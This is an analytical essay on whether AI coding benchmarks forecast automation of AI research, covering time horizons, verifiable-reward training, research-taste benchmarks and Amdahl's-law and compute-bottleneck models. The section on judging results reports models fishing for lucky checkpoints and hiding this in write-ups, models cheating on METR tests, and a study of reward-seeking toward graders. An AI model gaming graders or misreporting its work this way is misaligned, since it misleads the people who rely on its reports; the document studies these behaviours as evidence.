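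Researchers also have good reason to delegate tasks that an agent will probably fail. If writing the request and checking the result take 20 minutes, and a success saves three hours, delegating saves time on average whenever the agent succeeds more than one time in nine. As agents take less time to supervise, researchers will probably delegate more of these tasks, which lowers the success rate even as the agents become more useful. An 80% horizon measured at work therefore partly reflects how cautious researchers are about what they delegate. This weakens Naam's argument that a slow-growing 80% horizon means slow-growing usefulness.

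On the other hand, the data leave out work that nobody delegates. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output at OpenAI. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. If researchers never delegate planning because agents are bad at it, success rates on delegated tasks could approach 100% while agents remained unable to do a large part of research. This possibility is the best remaining argument for the persistent-gap model, and measurements of delegated tasks can't rule it out.

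### What the next year should show

There is good evidence that agents' usefulness at work lags well behind their benchmark results. At OpenAI, the lag is at least a year, even after a generous allowance for impossible tasks. The evidence that the lag is growing is weak, because the growth appears at 80% success, where the estimates are least reliable, and hardly at all at 50%. A constant lag is the better working assumption for tasks that researchers already delegate, though it may be growing slowly, since the doubling time is five months at work and 3.6 months on the benchmark.

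Another year of data would make it easier to tell the possibilities apart. The table starts from the October estimate of 2.2 hours and assumes that success still falls with task length as it did then.

| | Real horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon in October 2027 | 22 hours | 12 hours | 7 hours |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks in October 2027 | 71% | 62% | 54% |
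| 50% horizon reaches a working month | Third quarter of 2028 | Second quarter of 2029 | Third quarter of 2030 |

The fastest and slowest cases differ by 17 percentage points on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Moving about a third of requests from serving code to monitoring would produce the same difference, so the comparison will be of little use unless OpenAI also tests its newer models on a fixed sample of older requests. EconoTimes reports that the company plans to keep tracking its agents' capabilities but has given no date for another update.

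## Whether training on checkable tasks separates coding scores from research skill

OpenAI's researchers rarely ask agents to do high-level planning, so the company's workplace data can't show whether AI is getting better at it. It may not be, because much of the training that companies give their models now rewards answers that a program can check. Such training could raise coding scores while doing little for research taste.

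### How the training works

In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a model makes several attempts at a task and a program marks each one, for example with 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In a simple version, the adjustment for each attempt is proportional to

$$(R-\bar{R})\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

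Here *R* is the attempt's reward, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over all attempts at the task, and $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model produces attempt *a*. The factor $\nabla \log \pi(a)$ is the direction of change that makes the attempt more likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

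The reward applies to the whole attempt, so if a model makes a poor choice early on but recovers and passes, training makes the poor choice more likely too. Such errors average out over many attempts, because poor choices lead to failure more often than good ones do. The method therefore works best when attempts take little time and compute.

Research decisions take a lot of compute to test. Suppose a coding attempt takes ten minutes on one chip, while trying out a research idea takes two weeks on 100 chips. The research trial uses 33,600 chip-hours, as much as about 200,000 coding attempts. The result also needs interpreting, since an experiment can fail because the idea was wrong or because the code had a bug. A company could pay people to rate research plans instead, but that would partly train the model to write plans that raters like.

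Training usually doesn't include choosing the question, because someone else sets the model's task. Benchmarks have the same limitation. METR's researchers, in a passage quoted by Transformer, wrote that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". Such a benchmark can't reveal a weakness in skills that it and the training both leave out.

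The recent acceleration in programming and mathematics fits this argument, because companies have deliberately targeted both fields and programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. But checkability doesn't explain every weakness. OpenAI's agents usually failed at writing inference and serving code, even though programs can test it for speed and correct output.

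Companies also cannot raise coding scores at will by training more on checkable tasks. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in this training might produce eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was less than a third as long.

### The case that skills carry over

Some of what a model learns from checkable tasks could be useful in research. To fix a bug, an agent has to guess its cause, choose a test that would rule out other causes, and drop the guess if the test contradicts it. A researcher does much the same with an experiment. A model that has practised on thousands of bugs might therefore get better at designing experiments, even without being trained to.

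Statistical evidence for a shared ability comes from the way benchmark scores rise together. The Epoch Capabilities Index predicts model *i*'s score on benchmark *j* roughly as

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sigma\big(\alpha_j(\theta_i - d_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $d_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_j$ is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is the S-shaped function used for time horizons. If one number per model predicts scores on dozens of different tests, those tests probably share a common factor, and research taste might depend on it too.

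But scores can rise together without any skill carrying over to another. Height and vocabulary both increase with age, so a sample of children of all ages would show a strong common factor, yet teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Newer AI models have had more computing power, better data and more training of most kinds, so their scores would rise together anyway. A steady rise in an index also needn't mean a steady rise in the ability behind it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

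Models with similar overall capability scores can differ widely in how well they do real work, as Epoch AI found when it tested models on tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. In November 2026, Epoch AI published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the ability that the index measures doesn't explain the gap.

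A direct test of transfer would give extra training on checkable tasks to one of two copies of a model, then compare the research skill of the two copies. Most available tests compare finished models, so they can show which research skills the models have but not which kind of training produced those skills.

### Designing experiments

The best evidence that AI has acquired research taste comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark by P-Zero Research. It separates taste from coding ability by having the model under test design experiments and interpret the results, while a second agent, the same one for every model, writes and runs the code. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, and each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

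Taste here means efficiency, measured by a compute multiplier. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the expert's computing power has a multiplier of 2. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

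Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no such acceleration. Both trends can be right if the experts' progress slows during a task, as in this invented example.

| Model's score after 40 hours | Time the expert takes to reach that score | Compute multiplier |
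|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 hours | 0.125 |
| 0.40 | 10 hours | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 20 hours | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 40 hours | 1 |

Each doubling of the multiplier requires half as large a gain in score as the one before. If a model's score improves steadily, its multiplier will therefore grow faster and faster as the model approaches the expert's level. The multiplier is still more useful for forecasting, since it estimates how much computing power better taste would save. But the three-month doubling time may partly reflect the shape of the experts' curve, and it could change once models are well past the experts.

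TasteVal gives the model a problem and a score to improve, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose a problem or decide what counts as success. Sherburn defines research taste to include picking interesting problems, but the benchmark is designed to measure only the experimental part.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in political science when they compared AI research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This supports the idea that skill at designing studies carries over to fields where a program can't check the answer, and suggests that choosing questions is a separate skill.

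### Choosing what to work on

Anthropic tested this more directly with pairs of research proposals. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, and the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair.

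Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time, Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, chance could move Fable 5's figure by about ten points either way, so the model may be barely better than guessing but is probably worse than people. The test's weakness is that it measures agreement with researchers' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones produced useful results, so a model with unusual but good taste would score badly.

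In the judgement tests by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for AI evaluations useful, but METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. Both findings can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being one its staff would want to use.

AI companies differ on how much of this work people still do. In September, OpenAI wrote that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the industry in much the same way. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had written in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions.

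These accounts may describe the same situation. Suppose a project involves 100 decisions about what to do next, and people make the five that determine what the project is about while AI makes the other 95. People then set the priorities but make only 5% of the decisions. A count of decisions is therefore poor evidence of research taste unless it accounts for their importance.

### Inventing a method

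Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent something as good as a recent human discovery it has never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its mistakes. SDPO improves on the basic method described above by using feedback such as error messages, which contain much more information than a pass or a fail.

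In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, to develop a new technique that would beat a strong baseline. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. At similar training times, its legitimate gain was 15% of SDPO's, and even this seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. According to Owen's full report, Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

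This result is weak evidence that AI is worse than people at inventing things, because Epoch chose a human technique that had worked. Most researchers who set out to find a better training method wouldn't come up with SDPO either. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and chips. The result does show that neither model could reliably produce a discovery of that quality.

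Missing research taste can't fully explain the models' failures, because they also fell short when they already had the idea. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper.

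The company Prime Intellect likewise found no fundamentally new method when agents competed to improve a measurable result. The best solutions combined ingredients similar to those already in the literature. But models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them, and how they interpreted noisy results. This is some evidence for transfer, since a test with an automatic score can still reward these research skills.

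Hall and Myers point out that AI has been solving very hard open problems in mathematics at a remarkable pace, so we shouldn't conclude that models can't produce new ideas. But a mathematician can state exactly what would count as a solution and can often check the proof with a program, while an AI researcher can rarely do either.

### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects that had no automatic score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, chips for experiments and internet access. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

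The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and they presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Originality was a smaller problem. One paper scored 3 out of 4 for it, and the agents proposed research directions that closely resembled those of the human authors.

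Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found. Across dozens of revisions, the agents never received a recommendation to accept from their own review process, but they mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

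Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected limits of this kind. However, the result doesn't seem to depend on one model or its software. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

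Some of these failures should be easy to train away, because a program can check whether an agent used its budget, kept to the page limit and asked for reviews as often as it was told to. Writing a program to check whether the agent should have abandoned its hypothesis on the second day is much harder. If the lack of checkable rewards is limiting research skill, the next few generations of models should manage their time and follow instructions well but still settle for weak evidence. If their judgment of evidence improves just as much, the case that training on checkable tasks transfers to research will be much stronger.

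Companies can already point to some large projects that AI has completed. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. The Decoder reports that Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt. But a developer training a small model usually knows which scores it wants to improve, so the Luna project is closer to TasteVal's tasks than to an open research question.

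### Judging results and pleasing the grader

Both models in Epoch's test of invention exaggerated their results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and took advantage of random variation. If a method scores the same as the baseline on average but individual runs typically vary by one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the baseline by luck alone. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its own.

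Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they couldn't tell how much of it was deliberate and how much was confusion. Whatever the cause, someone has to check the work carefully, which reduces the time AI saves. In Epoch's November tests, models also relied on their first attempts, were poor at picking out the most important findings, and favored their own work over better work by people.

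Training on checkable tasks could encourage this behaviour. It rewards whatever the grading program accepts, so a model can do well either by solving the task or by working out what the grader will accept. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward.

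A model could have good research judgement and not use it, because training has taught it to aim for a high grade. This is different from skills failing to carry over to research. Aiming for the grade raises scores on coding benchmarks, and METR (2026) acknowledged that outright cheating made its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol too unreliable to use. In open-ended research there may be no grading program, and the nearest substitute is a reader who might be impressed by an exaggerated write-up.

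The study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It used experimental versions of one older model, and the researchers had to teach the models about the conflict between grader and user. Companies can also add training that discourages models from trying to please the grader. Still, the study gives forecasters a reason to be cautious about any score a model could have learned to aim for, including scores for research taste.

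### Whether the gaps are closing

Where researchers have measured a skill more than once, the results have improved, some of them quickly.

| Skill | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments for a given problem (Sherburn) | About a quarter of the experts' efficiency in December 2025, as implied by the trend | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |
| Designing AI evaluations (Kinniment and colleagues) | "Clearly below the bar" in late 2025 | "Borderline above the bar" |
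| Epoch's own work | Best average of 65% in October 2026 | Best average of 82% in November 2026 |
| Choosing between research proposals (Baig and colleagues) | None | 60%, compared with 77% for people |
| Inventing a training method (Owen and Bye) | None | 15% of the human method's gain |
| Answering an open research question (Kirgis and colleagues) | None | 2 and 1 out of 6 |

In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65%. A few weeks later, Fable 5.2 scored 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. None of the six models in the November results fully met Epoch's standard on any task, so an average of 82% can mean work that is mostly right but that nobody at Epoch would accept as finished.

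The bottom three rows have no trend, and they include the tests that depend most on choosing a direction and recognising when it has failed. The missing trend does not imply a lack of progress. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better at their task than models from a year earlier would have. The models that failed their test are already out of date, as are those that Kirgis and colleagues used.

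These tests are hard to repeat. Once a paper is public, new models may learn about it in training, so Epoch has to find another discovery each time, and the next one may be easier or harder than SDPO. Kirgis and colleagues need authors willing to share unpublished work and spend days reviewing an agent's version of it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

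The gap between coding scores and research skill has therefore narrowed most clearly on problems that someone else has chosen and that come with a measure of success. On those problems, AI's research skill seems to be rising along with its coding scores, and may already exceed that of many experts. Coding trends are much weaker evidence of how well AI chooses problems. The most useful new evidence would come from repeating Kirgis and colleagues' "shadow evaluations" with the newest models and more papers. They plan to run them with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

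## How much faster research can get if only coding is automated

If AI became excellent at coding but never learned to choose good research problems, people would still have to decide what to study, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results mean. A formula from computer engineering gives a first estimate of how much faster their research could get.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* illustrates this with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Pre-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute, which is 15 times faster. The meal then takes 46 minutes instead of 60, so the cook finishes only 1.3 times as fast.

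For research, let *p* be the share of working time that goes on coding and *s* the coding uplift. If the work used to take one unit of time, coding now takes *p*/*s* and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The overall speedup, *S*, is the old time divided by the new time:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Take a project that needs 100 days of work, 40 of them coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes four days and the project takes 64, a speedup of 1.56. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 days, a speedup of 1.67.

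| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |

These figures are labour uplifts, and they affect whether coding scores can serve as a leading indicator. At a 40% share, a tenfold coding uplift already delivers most of the possible gain. After that, coding scores could keep rising for years with little further speedup in research.

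A tenfold coding uplift is also harder to reach than it sounds, because *s* has to include the time people spend on prompts, checking and repairs. If AI instantly writes 90% of the code and a researcher writes the rest at the old speed, *s* is 10 only if those tasks take no time.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) shows that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Coding benchmarks mostly track productivity at the tasks AI already performs, and provide little information about the share of tasks or the bottlenecks.

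### How much of research is coding

There are few good figures for the share of their time that AI researchers spend coding. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a range of 9% to 61% for ordinary developers, which would limit the speedup to between 1.1 and 2.6 times. Kwa assumes that AI researchers spend half their time coding, which would limit it to 2 times.

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which reports Owen's 2024 interviews, offers some indirect evidence. The two most optimistic participants expected that within five years, agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Judging by how they described their working time, this could automate at least half of their work. One of the more pessimistic participants described a productivity improvement of 20–50%. By Amdahl's law, a 20% gain is possible only if AI helps with at least a sixth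 of the work, and a 50% gain only if it helps with at least a third.

Coding's share of the work can also be estimated from results, such as the eightfold rise in lines of code and 30% rise in releases on GitHub. If developers were coding eight times faster, coding made up about 26% of the work behind a release. If they were only twice as fast and the other lines were padding, the share was about 46%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) uses Amdahl's law to explain a similar pattern, in which gains from AI coding tools are smaller for finished products than for single tasks. Neither result comes from AI research, where a project can end with an experiment instead of a release.

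OpenAI's 2026 data mostly describe what agents do, so they don't settle how much faster research can get. For its September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the six phases of Epoch AI's list of research tasks: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. According to The News International's *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (2026), the largest increases between late January and early August were in research and infrastructure code (198,200 tokens, or chunks of text, per researcher per day) and in technical help and review (158,800).

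Those numbers don't show how people divide their time, because when agents take over a task, their output on it rises while the hours people spend on it fall. OpenAI's November report tallies where researchers direct their effort, measured in workweeks, though OpenAI called the tally a proxy, not a full count of time worked. EconoTimes describes it by research area, reporting, for example, that contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. A breakdown by area doesn't show how much time goes to coding, since a safety researcher may spend as much time coding as anyone else.

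Agents add labour only to the tasks people can give them, so the amount of agent labour is also easy to misread. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent's day were worth a person's day on every kind of work, the company would have had about four times its usual labour. If people could give agents only 40% of the work, even unlimited agents would raise labour uplift to only 1.67.

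A share of 40% is therefore a reasonable value for an example, and anything from 25% to 60% would be easy to defend.

### Adding computing power

Faster staff still have to share the same chips. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If *L* is labour and *K* is computing power for research, both measured relative to their old levels and given equal weight, research effort is

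$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity σ measures how easily a company can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which with equal weights is √(*KL*).

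If computing power stays fixed and σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

$$Y=\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2L}}$$

This is Amdahl's law again, with labour as half of the process. The next table treats progress as proportional to research effort.

| Labour uplift | Progress speedup if σ is 1 | If σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
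| 900 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

If coding takes up 40% of research time, making it instant would therefore speed up progress by only 25–29%. The two elasticities give similar results in this case, but very different ones if AI takes over all research labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews in which five researchers at leading AI companies considered a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. They thought computing power for experiments would probably be the bottleneck. With that much labour, progress would be 30 times faster under one elasticity and twice as fast under the other.

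The equal weights are another guess. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, because staff account for about 70% of research and development spending in US data. With that weight and an elasticity of 1, a labour uplift of 1.67 makes progress 1.43 times as fast. But the 70% figure covers research of all kinds, and AI companies spend an unusually large share on chips, so 0.7 is probably too high for them.

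A survey in OpenAI's November report suggests a lower weight. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents. If those two losses are equally bad, a Cobb-Douglas function gives computing power a weight of about 0.59 and labour about 0.41.

The same answers imply an estimate of how much the agents help. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, labour uplift is 1/0.6, or 1.67, and research is about 1.23 times as fast. This estimate is probably too high, since a team would first cut its least productive members and least useful experiments. The question was also hypothetical, and researchers may never have faced such a choice.

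There is some evidence that chips are scarce. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the number of chips assigned to training and experiments on those models fell 59% in a week. Work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

The formulas also give the labour uplift needed for a given speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast. With equal weights, this requires a labour uplift of about 2.9 if σ is 1 and about 5.7 if σ is 0.5. That is why they call it "a much bigger deal" than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, automating coding alone could produce that uplift only if coding made up at least 65% of research time if σ is 1, or 82% if σ is 0.5. If the 1.7 is right, either AI was already helping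 with much more than coding or these formulas underestimate the speedup.

### Can labour stand in for chips?

A company short of chips could plan its experiments more carefully, or test ideas on small models first. The value of σ depends on how well this works. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

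Their method relies on prices. When computing power gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing power per employee. They therefore fitted

$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

where *H* is the number of staff, *w* the average wage and *r* the price of computing power. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. With an elasticity that high, doubling wages relative to the price of computing power would lead a company to use about six times as much computing power per employee. Labour and chips would be strong substitutes.

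Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with a different input, because useful experiments may have to grow as flagship models grow. They used the number of experiments near the flagship's size that a company can run, which is its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses to train the flagship. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

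An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing power falls by 90% while the flagship model needs 100 times as much of it. An experiment near the flagship's size now costs ten times as much. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its budget on chips. If researchers need raw computing power, the share rose as the price of what they need fell, which happens when buyers can replace one product with another. If they need near-flagship experiments, the share rose along with the price, which happens when buyers can't do without a product.

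The two estimates therefore differ mainly over whether researchers can use small experiments to learn what they need to know about large models. Forethought's interviewees were unsure. Some new algorithms work only at large scale, and no number of small experiments would reveal them.

The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power goes to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what went to training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-flagship experiments for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

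The first estimate is also sensitive to the data and price measure used. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it from 2.58 to 1.49, and measuring the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 would make labour and chips complements rather than substitutes.

Later work has refined the theory more than it has settled the value of σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu's finding that chips could be a bottleneck, but leaves computing power for experiments out of its model. METR's findings at Anthropic are more informative. With equal weights on labour and computing power, σ must be at least 0.43 for extra labour alone to make progress 1.7 times as fast. This supports Davidson's view that the strictest bottleneck arguments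 are wrong, unless extra chips explain the speedup, which is Tadepalli's objection. A σ of 0.5 is still entirely possible, and would mean that extra labour alone could at most double the speed of progress.

The chance of a runaway feedback loop also depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu show that if it is below 1 and computing power stays fixed, AI labour can't produce explosive progress unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, since human researchers alone could then set off explosive progress.

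### Cheap coding changes the work

Amdahl's law applies to projects with a fixed mix of tasks, but researchers change what they work on when coding gets faster. If a custom tool for inspecting training data takes ten minutes to write instead of three days, a researcher may build one for every experiment and find problems that would otherwise have taken weeks of thought to spot.

A second elasticity, ε, can represent how easily coding replaces other research work:

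$$S=\big((1-p)+p\,s^{\varepsilon-1}\big)^{-\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

Setting ε to 0 gives Amdahl's law. As ε approaches 1, the formula approaches $s^p$. With coding at 40% of research time and a tenfold coding uplift:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Labour uplift | Share of time people still spend coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.56 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.51 | 40% |

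Kwa's labour uplift of 2.8 for Anthropic came from an elasticity of 1. Amdahl's law would have given 1.8.

This reply is clearly right to some extent, because people do more of anything that gets easier. It is hard to say how much the additional coding speeds up research. Researchers will usually have done the most valuable coding already, when it took more effort, so the additional tools and tests are worth less on average. Many of the additional experiments also need chips. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began tracking them in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown significantly, so easier coding explains only part of the increase.

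A company could check whether Amdahl's law is too pessimistic by comparing the share of time its researchers spend on coding with the last column of the table. If coding gets ten times faster, the law is about right if that share falls from 40% to 6%, and far too pessimistic if it stays at 40%. The company could measure the share by asking staff to record their hours for two weeks every few months.

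### Better code saves computing power

Automating coding can also ease the shortage of chips. A bug may ruin a week-long experiment, and a slow program may keep a thousand chips busy for twice as long as necessary. Forethought's interviewees listed improvements such as fewer subtle bugs, better experiment design and better allocation of resources.

Savings like these are valuable because they increase the scarce input. If labour uplift is 1.67 and better code also lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, progress is about 1.8 times as fast, whether σ is 1 or 0.5. Without the savings, it is 1.25 to 1.29 times as fast.

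Whitfill and Wu's model contains a strong objection, however. If a faster program lets a company train any model with half the chips, the company will probably use the savings to train a flagship model twice as large. Experiments near the flagship's size then also need twice as much computing, so the company can't run more of them than before. Only savings specific to experiments, such as catching bugs before a run begins, avoid this problem.

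Those savings are also limited. If bugs waste 20% of a company's experimental computing power, eliminating them gives it 1.25 times as much to use, but that gain can't be repeated. Programs can keep getting faster, but the early results that Whitfill and Wu mention were modest. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent, found improvements that cut the time to train a language model by 1%. Today's agents are far better at this kind of work, which a program can check, so a much larger saving is plausible.

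Some items on Forethought's list require research taste rather than coding, such as designing an experiment that answers the question with a tenth of the chips. A coder that builds whatever people ask for will build a wasteful experiment faster, but the experiment will still need as many chips to run.

### Automation spreads to other tasks

AI is unlikely to automate only coding. If AI makes every task it can do ten times faster, extending its share of the work from 40% to 60% raises labour uplift from 1.56 to 2.17. Making coding instant while the share stays at 40% would raise it only to 1.67.

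*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this effect directly. In its model, each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. If μ is 0.5 and the human-only share starts at 60%, doubling the technology reduces the share to about 42% and raises the limit on labour uplift from 1.67 to about 2.4.

There is strong evidence that automation is spreading to some research work beyond coding. OpenAI's agents increased their output in every category of research work between January and August. They also took over some of the help that colleagues used to give each other. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments reported falling attendance, and one team stopped holding them. Fewer people posted in one of the main internal technical support channels, and those who stopped apparently didn't move to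 another channel staffed by humans.

But most of these tasks are close to coding. Troubleshooting infrastructure and watching training runs have fairly clear goals, and an agent can often tell whether it has succeeded. Researchers still rarely delegated planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

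This reply is the most likely to make Amdahl's law a poor guide to the next few years, and it also gives the least support to coding benchmarks. A forecaster who relies on it is predicting that AI will get better at work the benchmarks don't test. That prediction may well be correct, but the evidence for it has to come from measuring that other work.

### A superhuman coder without research taste

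The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* would supply roughly 900 times the coding labour, because it would be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Suppose such a system arrived while people still made all the research decisions, coding took up 40% of research time, and computing power stayed fixed.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Labour uplift | Progress speedup if σ is 1 | If σ is 0.5 |
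|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.67 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 15 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

Most of these speedups are below 2, far less than the 8.5 that Lifland guessed for *AI 2027* or the 5.5 that Jurkovic guessed. Starting from the most favourable figure in the table, 3.9, research could reach Jurkovic's guess if the coder also doubled the number of experiments the company can run on its chips. Reaching Lifland's guess would require almost five times as many experiments. Neither guess is reachable if σ is 0.5 and the only savings come from fixing bugs.

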